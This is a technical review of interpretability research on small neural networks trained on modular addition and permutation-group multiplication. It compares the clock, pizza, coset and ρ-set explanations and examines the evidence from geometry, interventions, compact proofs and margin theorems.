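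However, the logarithm describes how many frequencies are enough, and some networks learn far more. A network with one hidden layer and no embedding learns all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The result also can't show whether clock and pizza networks compute their scores in the same way. The model h(c) is a sum of clock scores with equal strength at every frequency, so it leaves out the pizza's factor that depends on a − b.

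### Equal phases give a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the networks more directly. They group all the first-layer neurons of one frequency into a cluster and ask what shape the preactivations of the cluster form over all p² pairs of inputs. The addition formula for cosines turns a simple neuron into

N = cos φ cos wa − sin φ sin wa + cos ψ cos wb − sin ψ sin wb.

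If the two phases are equal, the terms combine in pairs:

N = cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

Every neuron in the cluster then depends on the inputs through the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. The matrix of preactivations, with a row for each pair of inputs and a column for each neuron, therefore has rank 2, so its rows are points in a plane. In the coordinates given by the two numbers, each point is the sum of two vectors of length 1, so the points fill a disc of radius 2. This is the pizza's disc at twice the size, because the pizza averages the two vectors instead of adding them.

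If the phases are independent, the terms don't combine, and the neurons depend on the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The matrix has rank 4. The first two numbers give a point on one circle and the last two a point on another, and all such pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The linear projection (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄), which adds the two circles' coordinates, flattens the torus into the disc.

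Real phases can fall between these cases. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle g, a share sin²(g/2) of its variance lies outside the plane of the disc. For a difference of 11°, about 1% of the variance lies outside. If the phases are independent, the average share is one half, so the variance spreads equally over four directions.

Neither case produces the clock's circle, because the circle's coordinates are waves in a + b and simple neurons contain no such waves. Simple neurons fit the first layer so well that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice".

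The conclusion depends on how good the fit is. In an appendix, they report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention combine a simple neuron with a wave in a + b of the same frequency. They interpret this as attention acting as a nonlinearity too weak to produce the second wave in every neuron. So the architecture in which Zhong and colleagues found clocks does contain a clock component, although this component does not dominate the layer.

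### The disc in trained networks

The most striking evidence comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released as their main examples of a pizza and a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted the principal components of one cluster from each (frequency 17 in the pizza, 21 in the clock). In both, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A true clock would also need only two components, but its points would lie on a circle with none inside. In both networks, the cluster's total activation was also strongest when the inputs were close together on the circle and weakened as they moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated such dependence on the difference between the inputs, a − b, as the mark of a pizza.

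To look beyond two examples, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks on addition mod 59, using four architectures. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the embeddings and the other placed them side by side. They sampled neurons from these networks and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each one most. The pairs form what they call a phase alignment distribution. If a neuron's phases for a and b are equal, its pair lies on the diagonal a = b once the numbers are relabelled so that the neuron has frequency 1. A clock neuron, which is tuned to a wave in a + b, would peak along a whole line of pairs, most of them off the diagonal, so a concentration on the diagonal is also evidence against clock neurons.

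They compared architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. As a check, they repeated the comparison using each neuron's centre of mass (the average position of its activity) instead of its peak. The table gives the distances from their appendix.

| Architectures compared | By peak | By centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
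| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair on both measures. In the main text, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give even smaller distances for this pair, 0.0237 and 0.0181, without explaining the discrepancy. The difference between the two distributions is still statistically significant. Ordinary attention is also further than constant attention from the network that adds its embeddings, and closer to the one that places them side by side. Learned attention therefore seems to move the network slightly from the disc towards the torus.

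It is unclear how many networks they trained. They write in the main text that they trained 703 across the four architectures, but twice in the appendix that they trained 703 of each, which would make 2,812. The second reading seems likelier because 703 is not divisible by four. Either sample is large enough for the comparison. A bigger concern is that they trained their networks differently from Zhong and colleagues, including with different penalties on large weights, so the two teams may have sampled somewhat different populations of networks.

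For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids in a shape. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained networks with one, two and three layers, each from 100 random starts. The first layer usually formed a disc, except in networks with side-by-side embeddings, where it formed a torus. From the second layer on, the discs either remained or became circles, and the tori turned directly into circles.

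Betti numbers help in the first layer, where a clock should give a circle and a pizza a disc, but they are much less useful at the logits. For a single frequency, the logits of an exact clock form a thin circle, while those of an exact pizza mod 59 form a broad ring with a hole only about 3% as wide as the ring. Both shapes have one loop, so their Betti numbers are the same, even though the ring's width reflects the dependence on a − b that is in dispute. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the method sometimes missed small holes and classified the logits as discs.

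### Do shared discs explain the logits and gradients?

Zhong and colleagues based their distinction on later stages of the computation, using gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both metrics on their own networks, computing gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and candidate answer instead of a random sample of 100. Networks that add their embeddings and networks that place them side by side fell at nearly opposite extremes. Networks with ordinary attention spread widely between these extremes and overlapped with the constant-attention networks.

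On this view, the metrics detect unequal phases and how well a network's frequencies complement one another, rather than two separate algorithms. This is a good reason not to classify a network by whether its score falls above or below a threshold.

It is a weaker argument that the networks are the same. The two kinds of attention are 0.77 apart in average gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label an "extremely strong difference" in their own table. The gap is 0.21 in average distance irrelevance. Yet they conclude that the two kinds are "very close to each other under all metrics". They also describe both as far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their main-text claim that both are nearly the same as the network that adds its embeddings.

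The disc describes the preactivations, which come before the logits, so it cannot settle whether the two networks share one algorithm. Two networks can have the same preactivations for all 3,481 pairs of inputs and still have different gradients, which measure how the output changes when an embedding moves slightly. Moving an embedding also changes the attention weights under ordinary attention, but not under constant attention. The logits are computed from the preactivations through a ReLU and another set of weights, and Yip and colleagues showed that a network that averages its embeddings can still produce logits much like a clock's.

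So the disc is good evidence against the part of the clock account that says attention passes a circle to the hidden layer. It does not explain why the scores of Zhong and colleagues' clock network depend so little on a − b when a cluster in its first layer depends on it strongly. Clusters of different frequencies may compensate for one another, or the neurons with a wave in a + b may contribute to the scores out of proportion to their number. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention both possibilities but do not measure how much each contributes in that network.

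### Is a projection the same representation?

The network with side-by-side embeddings is the hardest case for a single shared algorithm. Its first four principal components each explain about 25% of the variance, as the theorem predicts for a torus. Its clusters respond about equally strongly to all pairs of inputs, and its logits come close to a true circle. We can see why by rewriting the simple neuron as a product:

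N = 2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) · cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2).

When the phases φ and ψ are equal, the first factor is the same for every neuron, so the whole cluster responds weakly when the inputs are nearly opposite. When the phases are independent, each neuron responds weakly at a different value of a − b. The average response strength across a large cluster is then constant, and the scores take the clock's form, cos(w(a + b − c)), even though the network doesn't multiply the embeddings before the ReLU. This would explain why Zhong and colleagues, and later Sager and colleagues, measured high distance irrelevance in networks with side-by-side embeddings. It also means that the architecture affects behaviour as well as geometry, since a single frequency should handle nearly opposite inputs well in a network with a torus and badly in one with a disc.

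Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that all four architectures approximate the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in the shapes of their intermediate representations. But this map is the addition formula for cosines and sines, so it restates the task in circular coordinates. Any network that starts from circular embeddings and adds correctly has to approximate it. If an algorithm is a sequence of intermediate quantities, then networks whose intermediate representations have different shapes may implement different algorithms.

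Linear projection is also a loose standard of sameness. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc but cannot turn the disc back into the torus. Projection can also flatten a torus into a line or a single point, and nobody would call those the same representation. "The same up to linear projection" is therefore a coarser description of the networks and does not show that they share a mechanism.

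The coarser description still predicts that the first layer will form a disc, a torus or something in between, but not a circle, which nobody had established before. It has also guided later experiments. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the map from torus to circle to predict that disturbing the frequencies these networks rely on is the most efficient way to fool them, and reports experiments that confirm this. But that prediction doesn't favour one shared algorithm over two, because a clock and a pizza would both be vulnerable at the frequencies they use.

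McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the strategy of a whole network, whereas earlier researchers used it for the computation on a single frequency. In an appendix, they borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates what problem a system solves (the computational level) from how it solves it (the algorithmic level) and how its physical parts carry this out. They place the approximate Chinese remainder theorem at the computational level. Understood this way, their claim is compatible with that of Zhong and colleagues, who compared how networks solve the problem.

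The claim that clock and pizza networks share a single algorithm goes beyond the evidence. In a shorter version of their paper, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded only that clocks and pizzas are "equivalent representations". This weaker claim is closer to what they found, at least for the first layer.

McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on other groups will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their own experiments cover only cyclic groups, and for permutation groups they rely on another team's finding that networks learn exact cosets.

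## The view that symmetry supplies features and leaves their combination open: group multiplication

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues found that networks trained to multiply permutations rely on exact cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had already given a different explanation of the same kind of network, which was that it multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues then found a structure that accounts for both teams' observations, but only about half of their own networks had it in full.

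The main test case is S₅, with the five objects numbered 1 to 5. The product xy means applying y, then x. A network with no attention and one hidden layer of 128 neurons receives x and y and scores all 120 candidates for the product. The full multiplication table has 14,400 entries. Besides the trivial irrep, S₅ has the sign irrep (dimension 1), two irreps of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6.

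### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues propose an algorithm that works for any finite group. For an irrep ρ, the embeddings supply the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy). The last layer scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) = ρ(xyz⁻¹). If z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, and no matrix in the irrep has a larger trace.

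For a cyclic group, this is the clock algorithm. The matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle t has trace 2 cos t, so candidate c scores 2 cos(w(a + b − c)). For the standard irrep of S₅, which has dimension 4, the trace is the number of elements that a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's score is therefore the number of elements it sends to the same place as the right answer does, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, a candidate that agrees with it on three of the five elements scores 2, and one that agrees on none scores −1.

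In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the traces of two irreps, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign irrep and 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. Of the hidden neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, 7 used the sign irrep and 2 were never active. They also recovered the standard irrep's matrices for xy almost exactly from the hidden activations. Deleting the directions that encode these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

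The recovered matrices are weaker evidence for matrix multiplication than they seem. If the scores follow the trace, each entry of ρ(xy) is a weighted sum of the 120 scores, which are themselves weighted sums of the activations. Each entry is therefore also a weighted sum of the activations, however the network computed the scores. The multiplication is the step that most needs explaining, but Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons perform it only for the sign irrep.

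The experiments covered seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, S₅, S₆, and A₅, the even permutations in S₅. In the networks without attention, a few irreps accounted for over 99% of the variance in the embeddings for every group, which supports weak universality. But the irreps a network used varied with its random initialization. Across 50 initializations on S₅, most networks used two irreps, typically sign and standard, while others used more or different ones. This counts against strong universality more than varying frequencies do, since relabelling cannot remove the difference.

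### Ruling out cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. For example, the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave 5 in place form a subgroup. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1.

Stander and colleagues noticed that a neuron's inputs from x and y each took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In one of their examples, a neuron tests whether the product sends 5 to 1. Its input from x depends on which number x sends to 1, and its input from y depends on where y sends 5.

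| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input from x, if x sends this number to 1** | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| **Input from y, if y sends 5 to this number** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The product sends 5 to 1 exactly when y sends 5 to the number that x sends to 1, and in that case the two inputs cancel. Suppose x sends 3 to 1. If y sends 5 to 3, the sum is 0. If y sends 5 to 4, the sum is 2 and the neuron is active, which rules out all 24 permutations that send 5 to 1. The neuron's output weights are therefore lower for those permutations than for the others. If y sends 5 to 2, the sum is −2 and the ReLU turns it into 0, so an inactive neuron doesn't show whether the product sends 5 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active in this case. There are 25 statements of the form "j goes to i", and ruling out the 20 false ones leaves a single permutation.

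Every network had at least two neurons that distinguished even permutations from odd ones. These worked in a similar way, with the even permutations as the subgroup. Other neurons used less obvious subgroups, such as the 20 permutations that send n to cn + d mod 5, with c not zero.

To find out how common the pattern was, Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, over 99.2% of neurons met a loose criterion for being constant on cosets, and most met a far stricter one. Deleting the neurons that failed the loose criterion left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

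They also disturbed the S₅ networks in several ways, and all the coset account's predictions about the effects held. Because the inputs from x and y have to cancel, reversing the sign of one should ruin the network, while reversing both should do no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the neuron would no longer lose negative sums. Noise that pushes sums upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes them downwards.

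But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add mod 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so exact cosets cannot explain how those networks work, though the approximate cosets that McCracken and colleagues define still could. The table compares the average accuracy over 128 runs on each task.

| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition mod 53 |
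|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with average 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change affects both tasks in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because networks without cosets pass them too.

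Stander and colleagues also argue against matrix multiplication. They found no evidence of it except in the sign irrep, where the matrices are single numbers. They think neurons seem to use single irreps only because functions that are constant on cosets tend to be built from few irreps. They also think the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both a candidate and the right answer. For the standard irrep, that count is the number of elements j that both permutations send to the same i, which equals the trace plus 1. The match between scores and traces is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

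The output weights provide better evidence. Their average correlation was 81.4% among neurons that respond to the same coset, but −0.2% among neurons whose subgroups are only copies of each other, such as the permutations that fix 1 and those that fix 2. Neurons of the second kind often use the same irrep, so a neuron's irrep is not enough to determine how the network uses that neuron.

The coset account is also incomplete. It does not specify which values a neuron should assign to the five cosets, beyond requiring that the right pairs cancel. If two of the values were almost equal, the inputs would almost cancel in cases where the product does not send 5 to 1, and the neuron could rule out almost nothing. The account also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the bias that the networks add to each score.

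### Five vectors in four dimensions

Wu and colleagues fill these gaps with what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute among themselves. The standard irrep of S₅ has a simple one. Take the five coordinate axes in five dimensions and subtract from each its component along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first becomes

b(1) = (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2),

and b(2) to b(5) have the 0.8 in the other positions. The coordinates of each vector sum to zero, so all five vectors lie in a four-dimensional space, where they are evenly spaced around the origin like the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. The dot product of any of them with itself is 0.8, and with any other it is −0.2. A permutation x sends b(i) to b(x(i)).

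In the circuit that Wu and colleagues propose, there is a neuron for every pair (i, j), with these weights up to scaling:

- input from x: b(i) · ρ(x)a
- input from y: −a · ρ(y)b(j)
- output weight for candidate z: −b(i) · ρ(z)b(j)

All 25 neurons share the vector a, which assigns a value v(m) = a · b(m) to each number m. Since ρ(x) preserves dot products, the input from x is v(x⁻¹(i)), the value of the number that x sends to i. The input from y is −v(y(j)). With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the neuron for i = 1 and j = 5 is the one in the coset example. Its output weight is −0.8 for candidates that send 5 to 1 and 0.2 for all others.

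Adding up the neurons gives

score(z) = −Σ b(i) · b(z(j)) × ReLU(v(x⁻¹(i)) − v(y(j))), summed over all pairs i, j.

Now let m = x⁻¹(i) and n = y(j). As i and j run through all 25 pairs, so do m and n. The dot product becomes b(x(m)) · b(zy⁻¹(n)), and applying x⁻¹ to both vectors leaves it unchanged. Writing g for x⁻¹zy⁻¹, we get

score(z) = −Σ b(m) · b(g(n)) × ReLU(v(m) − v(n)), summed over all pairs m, n.

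The inputs and the candidate now appear only through g, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The same argument works for any irrep with a ρ-set. It shows that the network is equivariant in both inputs and that the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs. The pizza algorithm lacks this property because its margin depends on the difference between the inputs.

The circuit avoids that dependence by combining every b(i) with every b(j). In modular addition, neurons with independent phases have the same effect, and these neurons produce a torus instead of a disc. But the number of neurons the circuit needs grows with the square of the size of the ρ-set.

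For the five vectors, we can also see why the right answer wins. The dot product b(m) · b(g(n)) is 0.8 when m = g(n) and −0.2 otherwise, so the formula reduces to

score(z) = C − Σ ReLU(v(g(n)) − v(n)), summed over n = 1 to 5,

where C is the same for every candidate. For the right answer, g moves nothing and the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, g reorders the five values, so the changes v(g(n)) − v(n) add up to zero. If the values are all different, some change must be positive, and the score falls below C. Wu and colleagues prove more generally, for a class of irreps that includes this one, that no candidate scores higher than the right answer, whatever a is.

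With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8. A candidate for which g swaps 1 and 2 scores 6, and one for which g swaps 1 and 5 scores 0. The trace would give both candidates the same score, so this circuit does not simply compute the trace. The right answer outscores the next-best candidate by the smallest gap between the five values, so a network needs to keep the values well apart.

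The formula also explains the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value. The changes add up to zero, so the positive ones make up exactly half of their total absolute size. The replacement therefore doubles every score, which lowers the loss of a network that is already accurate.

### How the two earlier findings fit together

Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights are irrep-sparse, meaning that they combine the matrix entries of a single irrep. Stander and colleagues found that a neuron's inputs are coset-concentrated, meaning that they are constant on the cosets of a subgroup with more than one element. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any such subgroup. The function that is 1 when a permutation sends 5 to 1, and 0 otherwise,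 is constant on cosets, but it mixes the standard irrep with the trivial one. Subtracting its average, 0.2, leaves b(1) · ρ(g)b(5), which has both properties.

This last function is a projected ρ-set, which is a function f(g) = a · ρ(g)b where b belongs to a ρ-set and some element other than the identity leaves b fixed. Every projected ρ-set is irrep-sparse, because f is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g). It is also coset-concentrated, because if h leaves b fixed, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)ρ(h)b = ρ(g)b, so f(gh) = f(g).

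For the converse, suppose that f(g) = a · ρ(g)b is not zero everywhere, and that f(gh) = f(g) for every g and every h in a subgroup H. Then a · ρ(g)(ρ(h)b − b) = 0 for every g, so ρ(h)b − b is perpendicular to every vector that the irrep's matrices can turn a into. Those vectors span the whole space, because an irrep maps no smaller nonzero space to itself. So ρ(h)b − b is zero, and H leaves b fixed. The images of b under the group then form a ρ-set, and f is a projected ρ-set.

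Wu and colleagues state the converse for every function that is irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, but it also requires the function to have the form a · ρ(g)b, with a single pair of vectors a and b. A counterexample is the function that counts how many of the numbers 3 and 4 a permutation leaves in place, minus 0.4. This function is irrep-sparse because it is a combination of entries of the standard irrep, and coset-concentrated because swapping 1 and 2 before applying the permutation does not change its value. But it equals b(3) · ρ(g)b(3) + b(4) · ρ(g)b(4), which cannot be written with a single pair of vectors.

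This exception matters little for the trained S₅ networks, because Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights closely approximate the single-pair form. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks learn a similar form when they use a squaring activation instead of ReLU and are trained on the full multiplication table.

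So the two earlier teams disagreed partly because their explanations were incomplete. Each had found one of the two properties that together describe a neuron's inputs, but neither had found how the neurons combine into a working circuit. Such a circuit needs every pair (i, j), with equal total weight for each pair and the same vector a throughout.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

This dispute shows that a plausible explanation can leave out something important, so Wu and colleagues tested theirs with compact proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had tried this method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A program receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad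 explanation can only weaken it. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, because a good one should yield a high guarantee from a short calculation.

For S₅, the program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit, the real network must give the right answer. The ρ-set explanation saves time because the idealized network has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so the program only needs to check one pair.

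Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Running each network on every input gave its exact accuracy, 100% on average, in 2.20 seconds. The ρ-set proofs took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of 50.4% on average. Most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%, and 45% of the networks had a guarantee of at least 95%. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The idealized coset networks scored the right answer above the others, but the limit on how far the real networks' scores could differ from theirs was much larger than that margin.

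The 0.75 seconds don't include the search for the explanation, so the time saved is smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues used an automated procedure to match each neuron to an irrep and a ρ-set, ran it several times per network, and kept the result with the best guarantee. The guarantees are still valid, and a high one is strong evidence for an explanation, because the program has checked that whatever the explanation leaves out is too small to change the answers.

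A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues caution. They had to make choices to turn the informal coset account into a program, and they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever it leaves open. Small errors can also add up until the guarantee is worthless, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies as a main obstacle to the method. The coset account scored 0% even though it correctly describes the neurons' inputs.

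### Why networks favour some irreps

The size of the ρ-sets may also explain why networks trained on S₅ learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard irrep, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. This result puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, who had expected networks to favour irreps of low dimension. Both irreps have dimension 4, and the sign-standard irrep performs better for the same total size of weights.

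Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for the sign-standard irrep. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the sign-standard irrep. The same calculation works for the remaining irreps except the sign irrep, which has a special circuit with only two neurons.

| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
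|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

(For the second five-dimensional irrep, Wu and colleagues give 12 vectors in one place, but their list of subgroups implies 10.)

The two irreps that networks learned most often, sign and standard, have the smallest ρ-sets. None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would not fit in a hidden layer of 128 neurons. Between these extremes, ρ-set size matches frequency less closely. Chughtai and colleagues report that networks learned the sign-standard irrep and both five-dimensional irreps about equally often, although one of these needs only 36 neurons and the other two need 100. Size predicts only a tendency, not what a particular network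 will learn, but it predicts the choice better than dimension does. It also depends on how the network combines its features, which cannot be determined from a list of irreps.

### Networks that share the features but not the circuit

All 100 networks had neurons that were both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, but Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the networks departed from the proposed circuit. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the other 55 and 50.4% for all 100, so the 45 must have had guarantees close to zero. Knowing that a network had both features was therefore not enough to know how it combined them.

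There were two kinds of departure. In some networks, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron, so the change of variables that eliminates x and y fails. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suggest that training had reached a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks use part of the sum to approximate the whole, much as the neurons that Yip and colleagues studied approximate an integral.

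If they are right, some of the 45 networks run imperfect versions of the same circuit rather than a different algorithm. Nobody has worked out a second algorithm for these networks, as Zhong and colleagues did with the pizza algorithm. The case that symmetry leaves the combination of features open therefore rests on networks that nobody fully understands. It would be stronger if there were two known circuits built from the same features.

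The departures also affected 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅. Missing pairs were more common for groups whose ρ-sets are large compared with the group, which suggests that the networks may run short of neurons. But Wu and colleagues had tried to reduce the number of missing pairs in the A₅ networks by using 256 hidden neurons instead of 128 and much weaker weight decay, and neither change made much difference.

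## How much of the representation symmetry determines

Symmetry turns a table of similarities into waves, but a network trained on sums never receives such a table, so theorists have looked for other reasons to expect waves. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down wave-shaped weights that solve modular addition. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that the best weights, by a standard explained below, must have this shape. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, derived waves from invariance without considering training. A proof by He and colleagues shows that training itself leads each neuron to a single irrep. These results depend on their assumptions.

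| | Network | Loss and data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | One hidden layer, squaring activation, no biases | Squared error, no penalty on weights, any modulus | Wave-shaped weights add correctly if the network is wide enough |
| Morwani and colleagues | The same, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons | Cross-entropy with a vanishing penalty on weights, full table, odd prime p | Every optimal network has one frequency per neuron and uses all frequencies |
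| Marchetti and colleagues | Complex weights, several activations | No loss; the output must be exactly invariant for every input | Each neuron's weights are an irrep, up to a linear map |
| He and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring activation, random starting weights | Cross-entropy on the full table, approximated for small scores | Each neuron ends with one irrep (and its complex conjugate), with probability 1 |

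### Correct networks without waves

A network can solve modular addition, and respect its symmetry exactly, without using waves. Morwani and colleagues describe one that stores the whole addition table, with two neurons for each pair (a, b). Both neurons receive 1 when the first input is a. When the second input is b, one neuron receives 1 and the other receives −1. Each neuron squares its total. The former adds ¼ of its square to the score of a + b, and the latter subtracts ¼ of its square. If both inputs match, the contribution is ¼ × 2² − ¼ × 0² = 1. If only one matches, it is ¼ − ¼ = 0. The right answer therefore scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. Shifting the two inputs by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves all the scores unchanged, as the task requires. Yet each neuron responds to only one value of each input, so its list of weights for that input has a single nonzero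 entry and contains every frequency in equal amounts.

This lookup network would work for any table, with or without symmetry, so something else has to explain why trained networks look different. Morwani and colleagues point to the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, for whichever pair of inputs has the smallest lead. Larger weights increase the lead, so a fair comparison must fix their total size. The theorem uses an unusual measure of size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. With this total fixed at 1, the largest possible margin, which waves achieve, is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)). The lookup network reaches only 2/(3√3 p²), even with its weights balanced as well as possible. For p = 71, the margin with waves is about six times the lookup network's, and this ratio grows roughly with the square root of p.

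An earlier theorem shows that when a penalty on the weights is added to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Gradient descent may not find those weights, but it came close when Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on addition mod 71.

Gromov's formula shows how a sum of waves can be largest at the right answer. It uses the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues later described, but with squaring in place of ReLU. Each neuron adds a wave in a with a random phase α to a wave in b with a random phase β, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a wave in the candidate c with phase γ = α + β. This produces several new waves. The phases cancel in only one of them, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Over all frequencies, this wave sums to a large value at c = a + b and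 to zero at every other candidate. The other waves keep their random phases and largely cancel one another in a wide network. Extra width therefore repeats the same frequencies with new phases and adds no new features.

Because the phases are random, the cancellation is never perfect at finite width, so *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the construction as one for the infinite-width limit. Morwani and colleagues choose the phases more carefully, so 4(p − 1) neurons are enough for an exact result.

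Gromov trained networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, a common optimizer, and in both cases found periodic weights with γ close to α + β, as in the formula. The formula also covers other tasks, such as n² + m² mod p. For that task, the weights are waves in n² instead of n, so the structure of the table, rather than the ordinary order of the numbers, determines which inputs lie next to each other on a circle.

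### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

The theorems about margins and training both rest on a short calculation. Suppose a neuron has weights u and v for the two inputs and w for the scores, so it adds w(c) · (u(a) + v(b))² to the score of c. Its average advantage is how much more it adds to the right answer's score than to the average answer's score, averaged over all pairs of inputs. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² contribute nothing to this advantage, because one input alone carries no information about the sum, so only 2u(a)v(b)w(a + b) remains.

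Now write u, v and w as sums of waves, with amplitudes Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ and phases αₖ, βₖ and γₖ. For an odd modulus, and leaving out any constant part of the weights, the products of waves with different frequencies average to zero, and the result is

advantage = ½ Σ AₖBₖCₖ cos(αₖ + βₖ − γₖ), summed over frequencies k.

Each cosine is largest when γₖ = αₖ + βₖ, which is Gromov's condition on the phases. If the squares of the amplitudes in each of the three lists add up to 1, the sum of the products AₖBₖCₖ is largest only when the neuron uses a single frequency, which makes the sum 1. If the neuron spreads its weights evenly over two frequencies, each amplitude is 1/√2 and the sum is 2 × (1/√2)³, or 0.71. With four frequencies it is 0.5. The sum can't exceed 1 because it is at most the largest Cₖ times the sum of AₖBₖ, and neither of those can exceed 1.

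This shows which neuron is best, but not that training produces it. He et al. supply that step by starting the network with scores near zero, so that it gives every answer almost the same probability. Cross-entropy then pushes up the right answer's score and pushes down every score, including that one, equally. Reducing the loss is then the same as increasing each neuron's average advantage, and the neurons don't affect one another.

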